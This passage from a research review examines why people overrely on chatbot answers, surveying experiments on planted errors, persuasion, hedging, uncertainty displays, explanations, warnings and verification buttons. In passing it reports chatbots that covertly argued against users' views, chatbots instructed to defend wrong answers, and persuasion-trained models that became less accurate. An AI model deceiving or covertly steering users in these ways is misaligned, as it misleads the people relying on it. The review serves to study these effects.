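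### Whether it was unreasonable to follow the advice

The fall in abstention could be sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the tool was usually wrong, but whether it is sensible to follow an adviser depends on what one could know beforehand, and participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone who expects to be right 28% of the time alone and expects a chatbot to be right 75% of the time should take the chatbot's answer and be about 75% confident in it, which is close to what participants reported.

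Such an expectation would not be foolish with a current chatbot. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the three identified the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the other questions. It is also unknown whether people abstain as rarely when the advice is usually correct, or how much that would matter if they did. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

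The puzzles are better evidence that people accept answers without examining them, because anyone can check an answer by adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. Someone who does not remember the turtle cannot work out its colour. Participants who received feedback also had evidence that the chatbot made mistakes, yet they still followed 58% of the wrong answers they consulted. Justified trust does not easily explain this, although some of them would have made the same mistakes alone.

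Neither set of experiments shows how much of this is due to fluency, because the researchers varied whether advice was available and whether it was right, but not how well it was written. A clumsily written wrong answer might have done nearly as much damage. Marcoccia and colleagues list several possible explanations for the fall in abstention: people may trust AI, having an answer available may make committing to one feel less risky, or fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make people pause.

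### Planted errors and real conversations

Film trivia and puzzles also differ from what most people do with chatbots. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people more realistic tasks, with help from GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers used hidden instructions to plant 11 errors in the help with the article, such as "cells" instead of "particles" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out, and 20 in the travel advice, including wrong admission prices. Participants could have caught the errors by rereading the article or searching the web. For these two tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the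 finished work.

On the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. Careful reading of the task at the start was associated with low overreliance on both the article and trip-planning tasks, and never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. In the survival task, some people hesitated before questioning the chatbot and then adopted its answer anyway. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again could not expose those errors.

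These are correlations, and the link with copying is partly automatic, since a pasted paragraph contains the chatbot's errors. The conditions also encouraged reliance, because participants were told to use the chatbot and needed it to finish in time. Still, people given the same fluent errors handled them quite differently, and those who had formed their own idea of the task tended to do better.

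Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined two large collections of real chatbot conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. They found 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for support or disputing it. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those the model had labelled as checking or challenging.

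Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, so the other 71% may combine overreliance with appropriate reliance, in which a user moves on from a right answer. The records also omit any facts that users checked elsewhere, such as in another browser tab, and the last answer in each conversation, which got no reply but which the user may have acted on. The 28.7% suggests that people question chatbots fairly often when the subject is their own problem, but it does not measure how often they check successfully, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system for the reply.

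The same conversations support Magnus's point about style. Nearly a third of the answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations sometimes omitted sources that users had seen, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Being persuaded by an argument

Accepting an answer without examining it is different from being persuaded by an argument. On the film questions, people received a brief reply with no argument, and most had no opinion to give up. In political persuasion, people often start with an opinion, and the chatbot has to give them reasons to change it.

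In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information. Where they increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

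This result connects the two processes. Someone can be persuaded by a chatbot's reasoning and overrely on the chatbot at the same time. They may weigh an argument carefully and still take its facts on trust, because checking a dozen claims takes far longer than reading them.

Models have also become very good at open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

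Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The difference may partly be due to exposure, since the covert arguments appeared only when the topic came up and the open conversation was devoted to it. The result is reassuring about slow, hidden influence on political opinions, but less so about factual questions on which a user has no view, where a brief wrong answer was enough to replace "I don't know".

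## Whether stated uncertainty, sources and checks help users judge an answer

Users would depend less on tone if a chatbot showed how likely it was to be right, cited sources, explained its answers or offered a way to check them. Researchers have tested all of these features, usually by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers. A feature that only makes people more suspicious will lower their trust in right answers as well as wrong ones, so a good test has to measure whether people can tell the two apart.

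### Measuring a user's judgement

Users can be well or badly calibrated, just as models can. Researchers ask them how likely each answer is to be right, then compare their ratings with the facts. A common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that contain more answers:

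ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, confₘ is their average confidence, and accₘ is the share of them that were right. An ECE of 0 is the best possible score.

For discrimination, researchers use the *area under the curve* (AUC). They take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the user rated the right one higher. A tie counts as half:

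AUC = (pairs with the right answer rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right. A user who rates every answer at 90% has an ECE of 0.30, while one who rates every answer at 60% has an ECE of 0. Neither user's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so all 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties and the AUC is 0.5. A third user gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. This user also has an ECE of 0, but rates the right answer higher in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750, for an AUC of 0.81.

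### How much of a model's confidence reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures in experiments with 301 people and three older models. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence. The researchers calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers or, for trivia questions, used the probability it gave to its own answer being true.

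| | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUC | PaLM 2: ECE | PaLM 2: AUC | GPT-4o: ECE | GPT-4o: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so participants who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation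 for their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, because someone with high expectations can still rate right answers higher.

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not improve their judgement, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for just a statement of about nine words. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

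The last row of the table comes from a simulation using the same ratings. The researchers kept a rating only if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings for "not sure" wording when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and for "sure" wording when it was above 75%. They chose these cutoffs using the same data on which they measured the improvement, which overstates it. But averaged across all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations.

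Participants did not answer more accurately when the model's wording matched its confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers can learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not which answer is right. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of 20% each. A reader who knows nothing about the subject therefore has the best chance of being right by keeping the model's answer, even if they correctly believe it is probably wrong. Hedges should be more useful to people who can look up the answer or leave the question blank.

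### Hedges and confidence scores

How a model words its doubt also affects how much users rely on its answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and co-authors tested hedges in answers to medical questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers in that experiment. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective, possibly because readers take it as a remark about the subject rather than the particular answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that, in the same experiment, participants with AI were still less accurate overall than those without it, even though they could consult other sources.

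Readers also interpret hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o used a weak phrase, such as "I think", in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. When it used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

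Frequent hedging in Japanese may not protect users much, because Rathi and colleagues found that readers discount it. They gave bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. The same people relied on hedged answers significantly more often in Japanese than in English. Speakers of Japanese hedge routinely, so they may take a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on those that express certainty. This makes the bias of reward models towards plain answers more worrying.

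A single hedge or score for a whole answer cannot show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested more detailed displays with 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers. The AI answered four of the questions correctly. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

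| Uncertainty displayed for | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading individual words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

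The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information, and clicked a source link on 32% instead of 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the AI and its uncertainty cues. Some of the drop may have been sensible, because it seems to have been mostly on questions the AI got right. People with the diagram searched on 16% of those questions and 34% of the ones it got wrong.

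This experiment is a better test of current displays than of uncertainty information in general. The researchers deliberately chose answers without regard to the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and models' estimates are often overconfident. They also calculated and displayed uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the amount of detail may not have caused the difference in results.

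### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can help a user find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and co-authors in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

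Palod and colleagues then compared different kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, which most of the participants could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers defined *false trust* as the share of the answers a person accepted that were wrong. Accepting answers at random would give 50%.

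| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although they write in their introduction that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. The one-sided argument did persuade people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it also persuaded them to accept many more right ones. Arguments for and against look best overall, because they clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary was the only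 other addition that did both, and its effect was smaller. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of 6 or 7 points in accuracy could easily be chance.

Acceptance was more strongly linked to what participants thought of the explanation. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People can evidently feel that they understand an answer without being better able to judge it, so their own ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

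Evidence from an outside source should be harder to fake than an argument from the same model. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI answer into claims and matches each one with evidence from research papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and points in the papers that the answer leaves out. They tested it with 26 researchers at NASA, who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. For comparison, each researcher also used an interface with ordinary source citations.

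The PaperTrail interface lowered average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the AI's text. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that a participant had changed nothing, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface took attention away from editing, since they had advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task.

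The unchanged score does not show that PaperTrail failed to prevent overreliance, because it measures how many words people changed, not whether the changes corrected errors. Someone who checked a draft, found one false number and fixed it would still score close to 1. Martin-Boyle and colleagues show that detailed evidence can make experts more wary, but counting the errors left in the drafts would have better tested whether it made them more accurate.

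### Warnings and verification buttons

A general warning is much easier to add than evidence for each claim. German researchers tested such a warning in an experiment where 508 people read a chatbot's advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. More than half failed a check on whether they had taken in the information about sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

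But the advice about sunscreen was correct, so the experiment could not show whether a warning protects people from errors. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing 419 people a mixture of right answers, subtle errors and blatant ones. For a question about the colour of the sun from space, for example, the right answer was white, the subtle error was pale violet and the blatant one was neon green. Half of the participants saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

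| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | Right answers | Subtle errors | Blatant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the errors without lowering belief in the right answers, so it helped participants tell them apart. The effect was small, and smaller still for subtle errors. Even with the warning, participants rated the subtle errors slightly above the middle of the scale. Nahar and colleagues asked for an accuracy rating after every answer, which may have made people more alert than they would be in an ordinary chat.

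Liao and Sundar compared a warning with active checking in *Chat but Verify*, the experiment on conversational style that McVerry describes. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar randomly gave participants a warning icon, a button they could click to check the information, a button they had to click, or none of these. They also varied how conversational the assistant was.

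A conversational tone increased trust by weakening what Liao and Sundar call the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In the second sunscreen experiment, 1,059 people rated advice as more credible when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. This happened whether they believed the source was a chatbot or a human scientist, although they trusted the scientist more. Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!". When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often.

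The warning icon was not enough to counter the false health information. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button to verify the information, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. This seems to favour active checking, but people who choose to click may already be more doubtful. If so, comparing them with people who did not click would make the button look more effective than it is.

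Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult questions, a chatbot that was right on half of them, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

Liao and Sundar assigned people at random to a button they were required to click. If those people trusted the false information less than people with no button, a difference in prior attitudes could not explain the result. The abstract gives a single result for acting on the verification option and does not separate required clicks from voluntary ones, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the effect came from checking. Liao and Sundar also used only false information, so lower trust was always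 the right response. The same button might have had a different effect on trust in correct advice.

The value of checking an answer also depends on the source people consult. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, using other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches did not. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one, so people who searched the web could easily find pages that seemed to confirm the error. Web searches should be more useful on questions where the easiest page to find is accurate.

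### Rejecting right answers

Making users more doubtful can also lead to *underreliance*, which means rejecting a system's correct answers. Yazan and colleagues saw underreliance among people who always checked, because these people wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. They had formed this expectation themselves, without a warning about the chatbot's accuracy.

The evidence that warnings cause people to reject correct chatbot answers is weaker. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news stories, but their own warning did not reduce trust in right answers. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants accepted 77% of right answers when they saw a percentage for the whole answer and 83% without one, but the difference was not reliable. Palod and colleagues report that several methods tested by Jessica Bo and co-authors reduced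 overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. That pattern would be expected if people also began to reject more right answers.

A general warning can do more harm when a model is more accurate, because there are more right answers for users to reject. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are right, and a warning leads users to reject two of the five wrong answers but also 5% of the right ones. They avoid two errors and lose nearly five right answers. The warning may still be worthwhile if users respond by looking up the answer, since each unnecessary check then takes a few minutes. The harm is much greater if someone ignores correct advice to see a doctor.
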